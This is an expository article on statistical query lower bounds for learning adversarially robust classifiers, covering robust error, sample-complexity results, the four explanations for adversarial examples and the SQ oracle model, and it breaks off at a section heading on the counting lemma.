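# Statistical query lower bounds for learning adversarially robust classifiers

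## Robust classification and the reasons it may be hard

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label, such as "cat" or "truck". In machine learning, an algorithm builds the classifier from labelled examples, and the usual test is how often the classifier labels new examples correctly. Many classifiers that do well on this test fail when someone deliberately makes a small change to the input. A change to a photograph that no person would notice can make a neural network give the wrong label with high confidence. The altered input is called an adversarial example, the change is called an adversarial perturbation, and a classifier that keeps giving the right label under all small changes is called adversarially robust. Researchers first studied such attacks on spam filters and malware detectors and later found them in image classification, question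 answering and voice recognition (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018, *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*).

Researchers still disagree about why robust classifiers are so hard to obtain. One possible reason is computational, meaning that no fast algorithm can find a robust classifier even when one exists and a modest number of examples is enough to determine it. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, proved that this happens for one artificial task and one broad class of algorithms. This class is the statistical query algorithms, which access the data only through queries for averages, never through individual examples. Such a theorem is called a statistical query lower bound, because it shows that any algorithm of this kind needs at least a certain number of queries to succeed.

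### Perturbations, radius and robust error

An input is a list x of d numbers, where d is the dimension. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so d = 3,072. With two classes, 0 and 1, a classifier is a function f that assigns 0 or 1 to every such list. The adversary replaces x with x + z, and a norm measures the size of z. The Euclidean norm ‖z‖₂ is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates. The maximum norm ‖z‖∞ is the size of the largest change to any single coordinate. The robustness radius r is the largest change, measured in a stated norm, that the classifier must withstand.

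A radius is hard to interpret without knowing the norm. A change of maximum norm r can alter all d coordinates by r, so its Euclidean length can reach r√d. With colour values running from 0 to 1, the usual CIFAR-10 radii are 8/255 in the maximum norm and 0.5 in the Euclidean norm, and Bunzel (2026) uses these in the benchmark *VanillaBench*. The maximum-norm radius allows each colour value to shift by about 3% of its range. Over 3,072 values, the resulting change can have a Euclidean length of up to 1.74, more than three times the Euclidean radius.

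Suppose inputs of class 0 follow a distribution D₀ and inputs of class 1 follow D₁. The robust error of a classifier f on class i is the probability, over an input X from Dᵢ, that some z with ‖z‖ ≤ r gives f(X + z) ≠ i. Its overall robust error δ is the larger of the two. At r = 0 this is the ordinary error, and it never decreases as r grows. It can increase sharply, because the points that f gets wrong may be rare and still lie close to nearly every typical input. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report a standard network that labels 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0%. Experimenters cannot try every z, so they run several strong attacks and count the images that are still classified correctly after all of them. Published robust accuracies are therefore upper bounds on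 the true ones.

The definition compares the classifier's label for the altered input with the class of the original, so it assumes that a change of size r never changes the correct class. This is not quite true for images.

A learning problem also needs more than one possible answer. If the two classes always followed the same two distributions, an algorithm could have the right classifier built in and ignore the data. A classification task is therefore a family of pairs of distributions (D₀, D₁). The learner knows the family but not which pair it faces. It receives n independent examples from each class and must output a classifier that is robust for that pair. Bubeck and colleagues call a task robustly learnable with n examples if some algorithm succeeds with probability at least 2/3 on every pair in the family. The 2/3 is a convention, since using about log(1/η) times as many examples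 reduces the chance of failure to any chosen η. The definition doesn't limit computing time, so a task can be robustly learnable in this sense and still be computationally infeasible.

### Altered inputs and corrupted training data

In adversarially robust classification, the training examples are clean, and the adversary acts on inputs to the trained classifier "at the testing stage" (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020, *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*). Security researchers call this evasion. In learning theory, "robust" can also refer to learning from corrupted training data. Tampering with that data is called poisoning, which *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) for the US standards agency NIST, lists as a separate kind of attack, according to the OECD's summary. *Robust Learnability of Sample-Compressible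 Distributions under Noisy or Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) is typical of work on corrupted data. In its setting, the adversary may alter up to s of the n training samples, and the learner must still estimate the distribution behind them.

Robustness to corrupted training data and robustness to inputs altered at test time are connected in two ways. First, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn built their hard task by generalising a construction that Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart had devised for estimating Gaussians from corrupted samples. Second, adversarial training, the most common defence against altered inputs, changes the training data, because the learner attacks its own training images to prepare the classifier for attacks at test time.

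### Gaussian inputs and exponential cost

A sample from the standard Gaussian distribution in d dimensions has d independent coordinates, each following the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating the space leaves the distribution unchanged. Each squared coordinate averages 1, so the squared length of a sample averages d, and a typical sample has length close to √d. The note *Thin shell phenomenon* (2025) discusses a theorem that the typical deviation from √d stays below a constant however large d becomes. At d = 3,072, the typical length is 55.4, and nearly all samples have lengths within 2 of it.

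A robustness radius can be compared with two lengths. The samples have length about √d, so the largest radius one could ask for is proportional to √d. Along any single direction, the samples spread by only about 1. A perturbation of Euclidean length 1 or 2 is therefore tiny compared with the whole vector, but it moves the sample as far as natural variation does in the direction the adversary picks.

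An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of d, such as d² or d³. In this literature, exponential growth means growth at least as fast as 2 to the power dᶜ for some constant c > 0, which may be well below 1. At d = 3,072, d² is about 9.4 million, 2 to the power √d is about 5 × 10¹⁶, and 2 to the power d has 925 digits. The same terms apply to the number of examples and the number of queries. They describe how these quantities grow over a sequence of tasks, one for each d, and do not by themselves determine the values at any particular d.

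### Four explanations for adversarial examples

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn listed four possible reasons why all known classification algorithms are vulnerable. They kept the list when Yin Tat Lee joined them for the conference version, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2019):

1. No robust classifier exists.
2. A robust classifier exists, but identifying it takes too many training examples.
3. A limited number of examples is enough to identify it, but the computation is intractable.
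4. An efficient algorithm exists and nobody has found it yet.

For any one task these exclude each other, though different tasks may have different explanations.

Tasks without a robust classifier are easy to construct. Dan and colleagues take two Gaussian classes with centres at μ and −μ, where every coordinate of μ equals 6/√d. The centres are far enough apart that the best ordinary classifier misclassifies fewer than one in a hundred million inputs. An adversary who may change each coordinate by up to 6/√d can move both centres to the origin, which makes the classes identical, so no classifier does better than random guessing. If instead μ = (6, 0, …, 0), the centres are equally far apart, but the adversary can shift the classes by only 6/√d in the one coordinate where they differ. For large d, a robust classifier then does almost as well as an ordinary one.

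The case is weaker for images. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) supposed that a generator turns Gaussian noise into pictures. They used Gaussian isoperimetry, a fact about how much of a Gaussian distribution must lie near any boundary, to show that no classifier withstands constant-sized changes to the noise. Bubeck and colleagues reply that people seem to be robust classifiers with a low error rate, so a realistic generator may well turn small changes in the noise into large changes in the picture. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) later tested people on a small scale in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They estimate that people label about 90% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, and that the attack has changed the other 10% so much that the original label no longer fits. Perfect accuracy at radius 8/255 is therefore impossible, but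 the limit is well above what networks reach.

In *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) also point out a gap in their own list. They describe tasks where a robust classifier exists as a mathematical function but no efficient program can compute it, so even a full description of the function would be useless. They propose rewording the first explanation to say that no *efficiently computable* robust classifier exists.

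The main evidence that a shortage of data makes robust classification hard comes from Schmidt and colleagues. In their model of two Gaussian classes in d dimensions, one example is enough for an ordinary error of 1%, but any algorithm needs about √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor, to be robust at a constant maximum-norm radius. Their experiments are consistent with this. A network they trained against attacks on CIFAR-10 fully fitted its training images under attack but reached only 47% accuracy on attacked test images. But √d is modest, and Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn proved that for a broad set of tasks, relatively few examples are enough to learn a robust classifier whenever one exists, if computing time is unlimited. This result requires some restriction on the data. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, give the example of distributions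 spread evenly over exponentially many well-separated points with arbitrary labels. Every labelling is robust near each point, but no label carries information about the others, so the learner needs exponentially many examples.

The two remaining explanations are that the problem is intractable and that nobody has yet found the right algorithm. Years of failed attempts are consistent with both. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has improved since 2018, when the best defence stayed below 50%. Among the 98 CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel compares at the maximum-norm radius of 8/255, the most robust reaches 75.28%. Its accuracy on unaltered images is 93.6%, against 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that, even with unlimited training images, current methods would need about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to match human accuracy under attack, or some 3,000 years on 25,000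 of the graphics processors of the time. More data alone would therefore not close the gap with current methods. Because the estimate extrapolates from those methods, it cannot show whether a much better one exists.

A lower bound can answer this question for the task and algorithms it covers. In the task studied by Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, an efficient algorithm can learn an ordinary classifier, and a number of examples proportional to d is enough to determine a robust one. But a statistical query algorithm needs exponentially many queries to find any robust classifier, even one that is robust only within a much smaller radius. The authors offer this as evidence that robust learning can be intractable, and they name proving a similar result for natural distributions as the most important open problem.

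Other explanations concern the trained network itself. Salvatore and colleagues found that the images that a standard network confidently assigns to one CIFAR-10 class fill about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, against roughly 20 for natural images of a class, so any picture lies close to every class. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute adversarial examples to superposition, the packing of more features into a network's internal representation than it has dimensions, but note that there is no consensus on the mechanism. These accounts describe how a trained network is fragile and are compatible with most of the list, since training may produce a fragile network because there was too little data, because a better network is intractable to find, or because the training method is poor.

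### Three senses of "Gaussian data"

Much of the theory assumes Gaussian data, which can mean any of three set-ups that differ greatly in difficulty. In the first, each class is a single Gaussian with its own centre, and learning a robust classifier is not computationally hard. In the second, used by Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, the data are standard Gaussian in every direction except those of a hidden low-dimensional subspace, where the two classes differ. This problem is hard for statistical query algorithms. In the third, the inputs are exactly standard Gaussian and each has a label. This problem is hard when the labels contain arbitrary noise and the required accuracy increases.

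When each class is a single Gaussian, simple formulas are enough to find a robust classifier. For two classes centred at μ and −μ, with μ known, *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) gives the best linear classifier against maximum-norm changes of size r. Its weights are the coordinates of μ, each moved towards zero by r, stopping at zero. When the centre and the covariance are unknown, the efficient algorithm of Dan and colleagues estimates both by averaging over the examples and then solves a convex optimisation problem. The resulting classifier's robust error exceeds the best possible by an amount that shrinks in proportion to d/n. The method uses the data only to compute averages, so a statistical query algorithm can carry it out too.

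In the hidden-subspace set-up, each class is a mixture of many narrow Gaussians within the subspace, and the clusters of one class are set apart from those of the other. Anyone who knows the subspace can therefore separate the classes with a margin. Finding the subspace is hard because each mixture matches many of the moments of a standard Gaussian.

For exactly Gaussian inputs, the complexity of learning depends on how intricate the labelling rule is. Lange and colleagues measure this by a number K such that, for every r, at most a share Kr of the inputs lies within distance r of the rule's boundary. To come within ε of the error of the best such rule, statistical query algorithms need complexity at least d to a power proportional to K²/ε². For fixed K and ε this is polynomial in d, but halving ε quadruples the exponent. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces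 Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) reports strong computational barriers even for halfspaces, which split space along a flat plane, when an adversary chooses the label noise. The lower bound that Lange and colleagues cite already holds for learners that ignore robustness, and at small radii their own robust algorithm matches it up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. The noise therefore makes learning hard in this set-up and robustness adds little difficulty, whereas in the hidden-subspace task only robust learning is hard.

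## How many examples robust learning needs

If a robust classifier exists and the set of candidate classifiers is not too large, a learner with unlimited computing time can find a robust one from fairly few examples.

### Choosing the best of finitely many candidates

Suppose that every pair of distributions in a task has a classifier with robust error at most δ at radius r, and let F be a set containing one such classifier for each pair. If F is finite, the learner can test every classifier in it using robust empirical risk minimisation (robust ERM). For each classifier and each class, it finds the share of training examples for which some change of size at most r produces a wrong label. It scores the classifier by the larger of the two shares and outputs the classifier with the lowest score. Let δ′ be the additional error that the learner tolerates. Bubeck and colleagues proved that a constant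 multiple of (δ + δ′)/δ′² · log|F| examples from each class is enough for the output to have robust error at most δ + δ′ with probability at least 2/3, where |F| is the number of classifiers in F.

The proof is short when δ = 0. The right candidate then never fails, so the learner always finds at least one candidate with no failures on the examples. A bad candidate, meaning one whose true robust error exceeds δ′, fails on more than a share δ′ of the inputs in at least one class. The probability that it has no failures on n examples of that class is therefore below (1 − δ′)ⁿ ≤ e^(−δ′n). By a union bound, the probability that any bad candidate has no failures is at most |F|e^(−δ′n), which is below 1/3 once n exceeds (log|F| + log 3)/δ′. So with probability at least 2/3, every candidate with no failures has true robust error at most δ′.

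When δ is above 0, even the right candidate may fail on some examples, so the learner has to compare imprecise scores. Let p be a candidate's true robust error and p̂ its score on the sample. By the Chernoff bound, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value, p and p̂ differ by at most about √(p·log|F|/n) for all candidates at once. With the stated number of examples, this is at most (δ′/2)·√(p/(δ + δ′)). The right candidate has p ≤ δ, so its score is at most δ + δ′/2. Any candidate with p above δ + δ′ scores more than that, so the learner never picks it.

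With δ close to 0, δ′ = 0.01 and 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, the formula gives 400 × 69.3, or about 28,000 examples, and the direct argument for δ = 0 gives about 7,000. Doubling the number of candidates adds only 277 examples to the larger figure. The dimension, the norm and the radius matter only through the number of candidates. In the hidden-subspace task, log|F| is at most proportional to d, so a number of examples proportional to d is enough.

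The computing time can still be impractical. A learner that tests a billion candidates per second would need about 40 trillion years to test 2¹⁰⁰ of them. Testing even one candidate on one example can be hard, because the learner must determine whether any change within radius r alters the label. Lange and colleagues point out that finding a polynomial's largest and smallest values within a ball is NP-hard in the worst case, so no efficient method works in every case unless P = NP.

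### Covering an infinite family of distributions

Most natural families of distributions are infinite, since shifting the centre of a Gaussian gives a new distribution. Bubeck and colleagues extend their theorem to such families with covering numbers. A cover is a finite subset of the family such that every distribution in the family is close to at least one in the subset, and the covering number is the size of the smallest cover. One way to measure closeness is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A classifier's robust error on a class is the probability of an event, so replacing the distribution with one at total variation distance δ′ raises the error by at most δ′. The learner therefore needs only the classifiers for the distributions in the cover. The earlier bound holds with the covering number in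 place of |F|, and the final robust error is at most δ + 2δ′.

Total variation is too strict a measure for images, because imperceptibly shifting every picture can produce a distribution at the maximum distance of 1. The theorem therefore also allows every input to move by up to some length s. A classifier that withstands changes of size r around the original inputs still withstands changes of size r − s around the shifted ones, because the shift and the adversary's change together have size at most r.

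This lets us count the distributions that neural generators produce. Suppose each class lies within a small shift of the output of a network that turns Gaussian noise into inputs. The network has m weights between −B and B, arranged in ℓ layers of at most d units each. Changing the weights by a in total moves the output for noise x by at most a·‖x‖₂·(dB)^ℓ. Rounding every weight to a fine enough grid therefore moves nearly all outputs very little, and the rounded networks form a cover. The grid spacing has to shrink exponentially with the number of layers, but the sample size depends only on the logarithm of the number of grid points, and this logarithm is of order mℓ·log(dB/δ′).

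The number of examples is polynomial but can still be very large. For a generator with a million weights, ten layers, d = 3,072, B = 1 and δ′ = 0.01, the bound is about 5 × 10¹⁰ examples if the unstated constants equal 1, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. For image-like data, the theorem shows that robust learning does not need exponentially many examples, but existing collections may still be too small.

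### One Gaussian per class

Schmidt and colleagues found that robust learning needs more examples than ordinary learning, but the increase is only polynomial, and simple algorithms can learn robustly given enough examples. In their model, the classes have centres θ and −θ with ‖θ‖₂ = √d, so a typical coordinate of θ has size about 1. Each coordinate of an example has noise with standard deviation σ proportional to d^(1/4). The learner reverses the sign of examples from the class at −θ, averages them with the others, and uses the average w as the weights of a linear classifier, which assigns labels by the sign of the score Σwᵢxᵢ.

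An adversary with maximum-norm radius r shifts every coordinate by r against the sign of its weight, which changes the score by r·Σ|wᵢ|. The average score of an unaltered input is about d. With a single training example, the weights are mostly noise of size d^(1/4), so Σ|wᵢ| is of order d·d^(1/4), and the adversary succeeds once r exceeds order d^(−1/4). Averaging n examples divides the noise by √n, so the classifier withstands the attack when n is at least a constant times r²√d. Schmidt and colleagues proved that this many examples are enough for radii up to 1/4. With fewer than a constant times r²√d/log d examples, every algorithm has an expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2, close to the 1/2 of random guessing.

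The gap also depends on how the data are distributed. In a second model from Schmidt and colleagues, each coordinate is +1 or −1 and agrees with a hidden pattern slightly more than half the time. Linear classifiers again need at least √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor, once the radius is of order d^(−1/4). But if the learner first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1, this removes any change smaller than 1, and one example is again enough. They found that rounding also greatly reduced the number of examples needed for robustness on MNIST, a collection of nearly black-and-white images of handwritten digits.

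For Gaussian classes, the plain average converges to the best ordinary classifier, which may differ from the best robust one, and when it does, more data cannot close the gap. The estimator of Dan and colleagues corrects this by moving the estimated centre as close to the origin as the adversary could move it. Let S be twice the remaining distance to the origin, measured relative to the noise. The robust error then exceeds the best possible by an amount of order S·e^(−S²/8)·d/n, and they prove that no method can do better except in lower-order terms. Since S·e^(−S²/8) is never more than about 1.2, a learner can get within ε of the best robust error with a number of examples proportional to d/ε, provided S is not close to zero.

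Dan and colleagues also show that, for distant centres and large radii, the excess robust error can be larger than the excess ordinary error by a factor exponential in d. The excess ordinary error is exponentially small in those cases, so this gap does not imply that robust learning needs exponentially many examples. An efficient algorithm achieves the optimal rate, so the model with one Gaussian per class has no computational barrier.

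### Guarantees for every distribution

The results above all restrict the data. Learning theorists also ask how many examples are enough for any distribution, if the learner only has to match the best classifier in a given class H. For ordinary learning, the answer depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension v, the largest number of points that classifiers in H can label in every possible way. If some classifier in H makes no errors, about v/ε examples bring the error below ε. Otherwise, about v/ε² examples bring it within ε of the best in H.

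*VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) showed that the ordinary method of outputting a classifier from the class being learned, H, can fail at robust learning. Its example starts with 3m points whose neighbourhoods do not overlap. Each classifier in H labels almost everything +, but has a weak spot, a single point labelled −, in each of exactly m of the neighbourhoods. No two classifiers share a weak spot, so the VC dimension is at most 1. The data consist of the 2m points near which one unknown classifier has no weak spot, all labelled +. After m examples, the learner has seen at most half of these points. Any member of H it outputs has m weak spots, and it cannot tell the unseen data points from the m points outside the data. On average, at least a quarter of the data points therefore have a weak spot in their neighbourhoods.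 Combining such classes for all m gives a class of VC dimension at most 1 that no "proper" learner, meaning one that outputs a member of the class, can learn robustly, however many examples it gets.

A majority vote solves the problem in this example. Any three different classifiers have their weak spots in different places, so at every point at least two of them vote +. Voting is called an "improper" method because its result need not belong to H. Montasser and colleagues proved that it can robustly learn every class of finite VC dimension. Their bound on the number of examples was sometimes exponential in v, which left open whether robust learning needs far more examples than ordinary learning.

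Two 2026 papers brought the number of examples needed for robust learning down to that of ordinary learning, up to constant factors. In August, *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) showed that order v/ε examples are enough when some classifier in H has zero robust error. Its method draws random samples from the training data, runs robust ERM on each, and takes a majority vote. In September, *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) independently proved the same result, and also reached order v/ε² for the case where no such classifier exists. These rates are the best possible for a guarantee that covers every kind of adversary, because one kind leaves the inputs unchanged, which makes robust learning the same as ordinary learning.

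Hanneke and Shaeiri give a short proof for the case with a perfect classifier. Their learner runs robust ERM on every subset of the n training examples and takes a majority vote of the resulting classifiers. The proof removes each example in turn, takes the vote using only subsets of the remaining examples, and checks whether an adversary can alter the removed example to make the vote wrong. Let q be the number of examples for which the adversary can succeed, with one successful altered input fixed for each.

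1. For each of these q examples, at least half of the subsets without it give the wrong label to its altered input. That is a quarter of all subsets. It follows that at least one subset in 16 is wrong on q/5 or more of the altered inputs.
2. A class of VC dimension v can produce at most (eq/v)^v different patterns of errors on q inputs when q is larger than v. Some single pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore come from at least 2ⁿ/(16·(eq/v)^v) subsets.
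3. A subset that contains an example is never wrong on its altered input, because robust ERM fits all the examples it receives. All the subsets with this pattern must therefore omit the same q/5 or more examples, and at most 2^(n − q/5) subsets do.

The last two steps together give 2^(q/5) ≤ 16·(eq/v)^v, which is impossible once q exceeds 60v. The average robust error on a new example is therefore at most about 60v/n.

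These theorems are consistent with the √d gap in the Gaussian model. Linear classifiers in d dimensions have a VC dimension of about d, so even ordinary learning needs a number of examples proportional to d in the worst case. The two-Gaussian data make ordinary learning unusually easy, since one example is enough, but they help robust learning less.

The theorems also leave the computational question open, because every vote depends on robust ERM. Montasser shows that if robust ERM is efficient for a class, robust learning needs only about v* runs of it, where v* is the dual VC dimension, obtained by swapping the roles of points and classifiers. For halfspaces v* equals v, but for some classes it reaches 2^(v+1) − 1. Montasser also proves that for such classes, a learner that can use robust ERM only as a black box may fail with fewer than v* runs, however many examples it has.

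All of these guarantees compare the classifier's label for an altered input with the class of the original input. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) also considers a definition that compares it with the true label at the altered point. Bubeck and colleagues describe robust learning this way in their introduction, but their theorems use the class of the original input. The choice matters because two labelling rules may disagree only at a point that almost never appears in the data but lies within the adversary's reach of typical inputs. No sample of reasonable size shows which rule is right at that point, yet the adversary can move inputs there. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) proves that, under the true-label definition, a learner can efficiently learn a class for every distribution only if the class is trivial, with at most two functions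 that differ on every input.

### A family too large to learn

Lange and colleagues' example of well-separated points with arbitrary labels shows that some limit on the possible labellings is necessary even under the usual definition. Their points form an error-correcting code, a set of bit strings in which any two differ in many positions. At d = 3,072, a standard counting argument gives a code of more than 2¹⁶⁰⁰ strings, any two differing in at least 10% of their positions. As points in space, the strings are at least 17.5 apart, so balls of radius 8.7 around them do not overlap. Suppose the data are spread evenly over these points and each point is labelled by a coin toss. A classifier that gives every ball the label of its centre has a robust error of 0 at radius 8.7. But a learner can only guess the labels it has not seen, so it must see half of the code to bring its overall error down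 to 1/4.

The example is consistent with the theorem for finite sets of candidates. Bubeck and colleagues' theorem gives a polynomial bound on the number of examples only when log|F|, or the logarithm of the covering number, is polynomial in d. Arbitrary labellings of a code of N points don't meet this condition, because there are 2^N of them, so log|F| is about 0.69N, which is exponential in d. Generators with polynomially many weights and layers of moderate size do meet it.

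## The statistical query model and how its lower bounds are proved

Bubeck and colleagues proved their lower bound for robust learning by limiting the learner's access to the data instead of its computing time, which let them avoid relying on an unproved conjecture such as P ≠ NP. A statistical query algorithm can compute for any length of time between queries, and its efficiency is measured by the number of queries it makes and the accuracy they require. A short argument about averages proves the bound for every algorithm of this kind.

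### The query oracle

Kearns, in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*, introduced the model, first at a conference in 1993 and then in a journal version in 1998. An oracle stands between the learner and the data, so that learning cannot depend on "the idiosyncrasies of a particular sample". For a task with two classes, Bubeck and colleagues define the oracle as follows. The learner submits a function h that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every possible input. The oracle returns two numbers u and v such that

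|u − E₀[h]| ≤ τ and |v − E₁[h]| ≤ τ,

where E₀[h] and E₁[h] are the averages of h over the class distributions D₀ and D₁, and τ is the tolerance. For example, if h(x) is 1 when the first coordinate of x is positive and 0 otherwise, then u estimates the share of class-0 inputs with a positive first coordinate. The learner may choose each query in the light of earlier answers, and at the end it outputs a classifier.

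The oracle may return any numbers within the tolerance, so the learner has to succeed even with the least helpful ones. Because every answer is guaranteed to be within the tolerance, the learner cannot fail because of an unlucky sample.

Kearns worked with labelled examples, so his queries are functions ψ(x, y) of an input and its label. If the two classes are equally common, the average of ψ is half of E₀[ψ(x, 0)] plus half of E₁[ψ(x, 1)], so it can be estimated with two queries to the class oracle, one for each class. The definition has barely changed since, and *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) still uses query functions with values between 0 and 1, and an additive tolerance.

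Kearns wanted a systematic way to design algorithms that tolerate wrong labels. Suppose that chance flips each label with probability p < 1/2. Let a be the average of ψ over the noisy examples, and let b be the average after the learner reverses every noisy label. If E is the average of ψ with correct labels and E′ the average with all labels reversed, then a = (1 − p)E + pE′ and b = (1 − p)E′ + pE. Solving for E gives

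E = ((1 − p)a − pb)/(1 − 2p),

so a learner that knows p can recover the noise-free average from noisy data. Every efficient statistical query algorithm therefore has an efficient version that withstands random label noise.

### Answering queries from examples

A learner with enough examples can simulate the oracle by averaging. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of h over n independent examples misses the true average by more than τ with probability at most 2e^(−2nτ²), so on the order of 1/τ² examples are enough for one query. According to Reyzin's survey *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020), keeping the answers to all Q queries within the tolerance takes on the order of log(Q/δ)/τ² examples per query, where δ is the permitted chance of failure. The total is about Q/τ², up to the logarithmic factor.

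With τ = 0.01, 1,000 queries and a 1% chance of failure, the inequality gives about 64,500 examples of each class per query, or 64.5 million per class in total if every query uses fresh examples. If the learner fixes its queries in advance, it can reuse the same 64,500 per class for all of them. If later queries depend on earlier answers, fresh examples are the safe choice, because such queries can fit accidental features of a reused sample.

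A lower bound in this model therefore shows that an algorithm needs either many queries or at least one query of very small tolerance (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2024, *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Learning Truncated Gaussians*). In the bound for robust learning, the tolerance is exponentially small in the dimension. Estimating the answer to even one such query by averaging would take exponentially many examples, so the oracle is far more accurate than averages over any data set of realistic size.

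The 1/τ² rule is too pessimistic for rare events. If h equals 1 on a share s of the inputs and 0 elsewhere, the typical error of an average over n examples is √(s(1 − s)/n). With a million examples this is 0.0005 when s is one half, but only 0.00001 when s is one in 10,000. *Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting Planted Cliques* (Feldman, Grigorescu and colleagues, 2012) therefore defines a stronger oracle whose error is at most the larger of 1/n and √(s(1 − s)/n). Since n examples might give an error as small as 1/n, Diakonikolas and colleagues cautiously translate a lower bound at tolerance τ into a requirement of order 1/τ examples.

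### Which algorithms fit the model

Many learning algorithms use the data only to compute averages. Logistic regression, for example, predicts the probability s(x) that an input belongs to class 1, using one weight per coordinate. It usually finds the weights by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves them a small step in the direction that reduces the average loss fastest. The j-th coordinate of that direction depends on the average of (s(x) − y)·xⱼ over the examples. Once the learner cuts off extreme values and rescales to the range from 0 to 1, estimating this average takes one statistical query. With d = 3,072 coordinates, 1,000 steps take about 3.1 million queries.

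The same holds whenever an algorithm minimises an average loss, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. This covers support vector machines, which look for the linear boundary with the widest margin. Moment methods fit even more directly. For example, principal component analysis needs the averages of all products xᵢxⱼ (4.7 million of them at d = 3,072). Reyzin also lists k-means clustering, expectation-maximisation and simulated annealing. Feldman and colleagues report that researchers later found a statistical query version of the perceptron, an early algorithm that corrects its weights after each mistake and at first seemed to fall outside the model.

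The main defences against adversarial examples also fit the statistical query model. In adversarial training, the learner computes the gradient on altered examples, but each altered example depends only on the original and the current weights, so the gradient is still an average of a function of one example at a time. Robust ERM also scores each candidate classifier by an average over the examples, so it uses one query per candidate. It would find a robust classifier in the hidden-subspace task, but the number of candidates is exponential. A lower bound on the number of queries determines whether choosing queries more cleverly could avoid this exhaustive search.

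Nearest-neighbour classification does not fit the statistical query model, because it gives a new input the label of the closest training example and so depends on where individual examples lie. Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving linear equations, does not fit either when the equations are over a finite field. In 2012 it was the only algorithm Feldman and colleagues knew of that provably has no statistical query counterpart.

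### Gradient descent with very fine precision

Bubeck and colleagues count stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, among the algorithms that fit the statistical query model. At each step, though, it estimates the gradient by averaging over a small batch of examples instead of the whole distribution. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, found that this difference can matter a great deal. The outcome depends on the batch size b and the precision ρ, which sets the rounding error in each gradient coordinate when coordinates lie between −1 and 1.

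Gradient descent here averages gradients over batches of b examples and rounds them to precision ρ. If bρ² is larger than a constant times the logarithm of the product of the number of steps and the number of weights, the batch average is so close to the true average that the difference is lost in rounding. A statistical query algorithm with tolerance ρ/8 can then simulate gradient descent. But if ρ is below 1/(8b), gradient descent on a suitable network can simulate any algorithm that learns from examples, including Gaussian elimination.

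The reason is that averages over a small batch take few possible values. Suppose the learner asks a yes-or-no question about b examples. The average is then a multiple of 1/b, and if the error is below 1/(2b), rounding to the nearest multiple gives the exact count. With exact counts, the learner can extract a single example:

1. It asks how many examples in the batch begin with a certain string of bits, and how many of those have a 1 as their next bit.
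2. It extends the string by a 0 or a 1, chosen at random in proportion to the counts, and repeats the question on a fresh batch.
3. Once exactly one example in a batch begins with the string, the counts for the remaining positions spell out that example bit by bit.

On average, this takes a number of rounds proportional to the input length. It works only because the same batch is used to answer many questions at once. Ke Yang had already shown that a learner who gets a new batch for every yes-or-no question is still weaker than one who sees examples, even if the averages are exact.

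For b = 100, the condition is ρ < 1/800, which ten binary digits satisfy. Ordinary computer arithmetic is finer than that, so rounding does not by itself keep practical training inside the statistical query model. But Abbe and colleagues build a special network whose wiring carries out the algorithm they want to imitate, and their theorem gives no reason to think that training an ordinary image classifier extracts individual examples in this way. A statistical query lower bound therefore proves a limit on gradient descent when the precision is coarse relative to the batch size, but is only circumstantial evidence of one when the precision is finer.

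### Pairwise correlation

A lower bound must cover every possible query, and there are infinitely many. The proof does this by comparing the distributions in the hard family with a fixed reference distribution R. For the hidden-subspace task, R is the standard Gaussian.

Let M be a member of the family, and write M(x) and R(x) for the densities. The relative deviation of M from the reference is

g(x) = M(x)/R(x) − 1.

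It is 0 where the two densities agree, 1 where M is twice as dense as R, and −1 where M has no mass. Its average over R is always 0. If a second member M′ has relative deviation g′, the pairwise correlation of M and M′ is

χ(M, M′) = E_R[g·g′] = ∫ M(x)M′(x)/R(x) dx − 1.

The correlation is positive if both members tend to exceed the reference in the same places, and zero if their deviations are unrelated. The correlation of M with itself is the average of g². This is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far M is from R.

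Relative deviations determine what a query can reveal. The average of h over M is the integral of h(x)M(x), which equals E_R[h·(1 + g)], and therefore

E_M[h] − E_R[h] = E_R[h·g].

A query can tell M from the reference only to the extent that h correlates with g. If the members' deviations are almost uncorrelated with one another, they are almost perpendicular as vectors, so a single bounded function cannot correlate strongly with many of them.

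### The counting lemma

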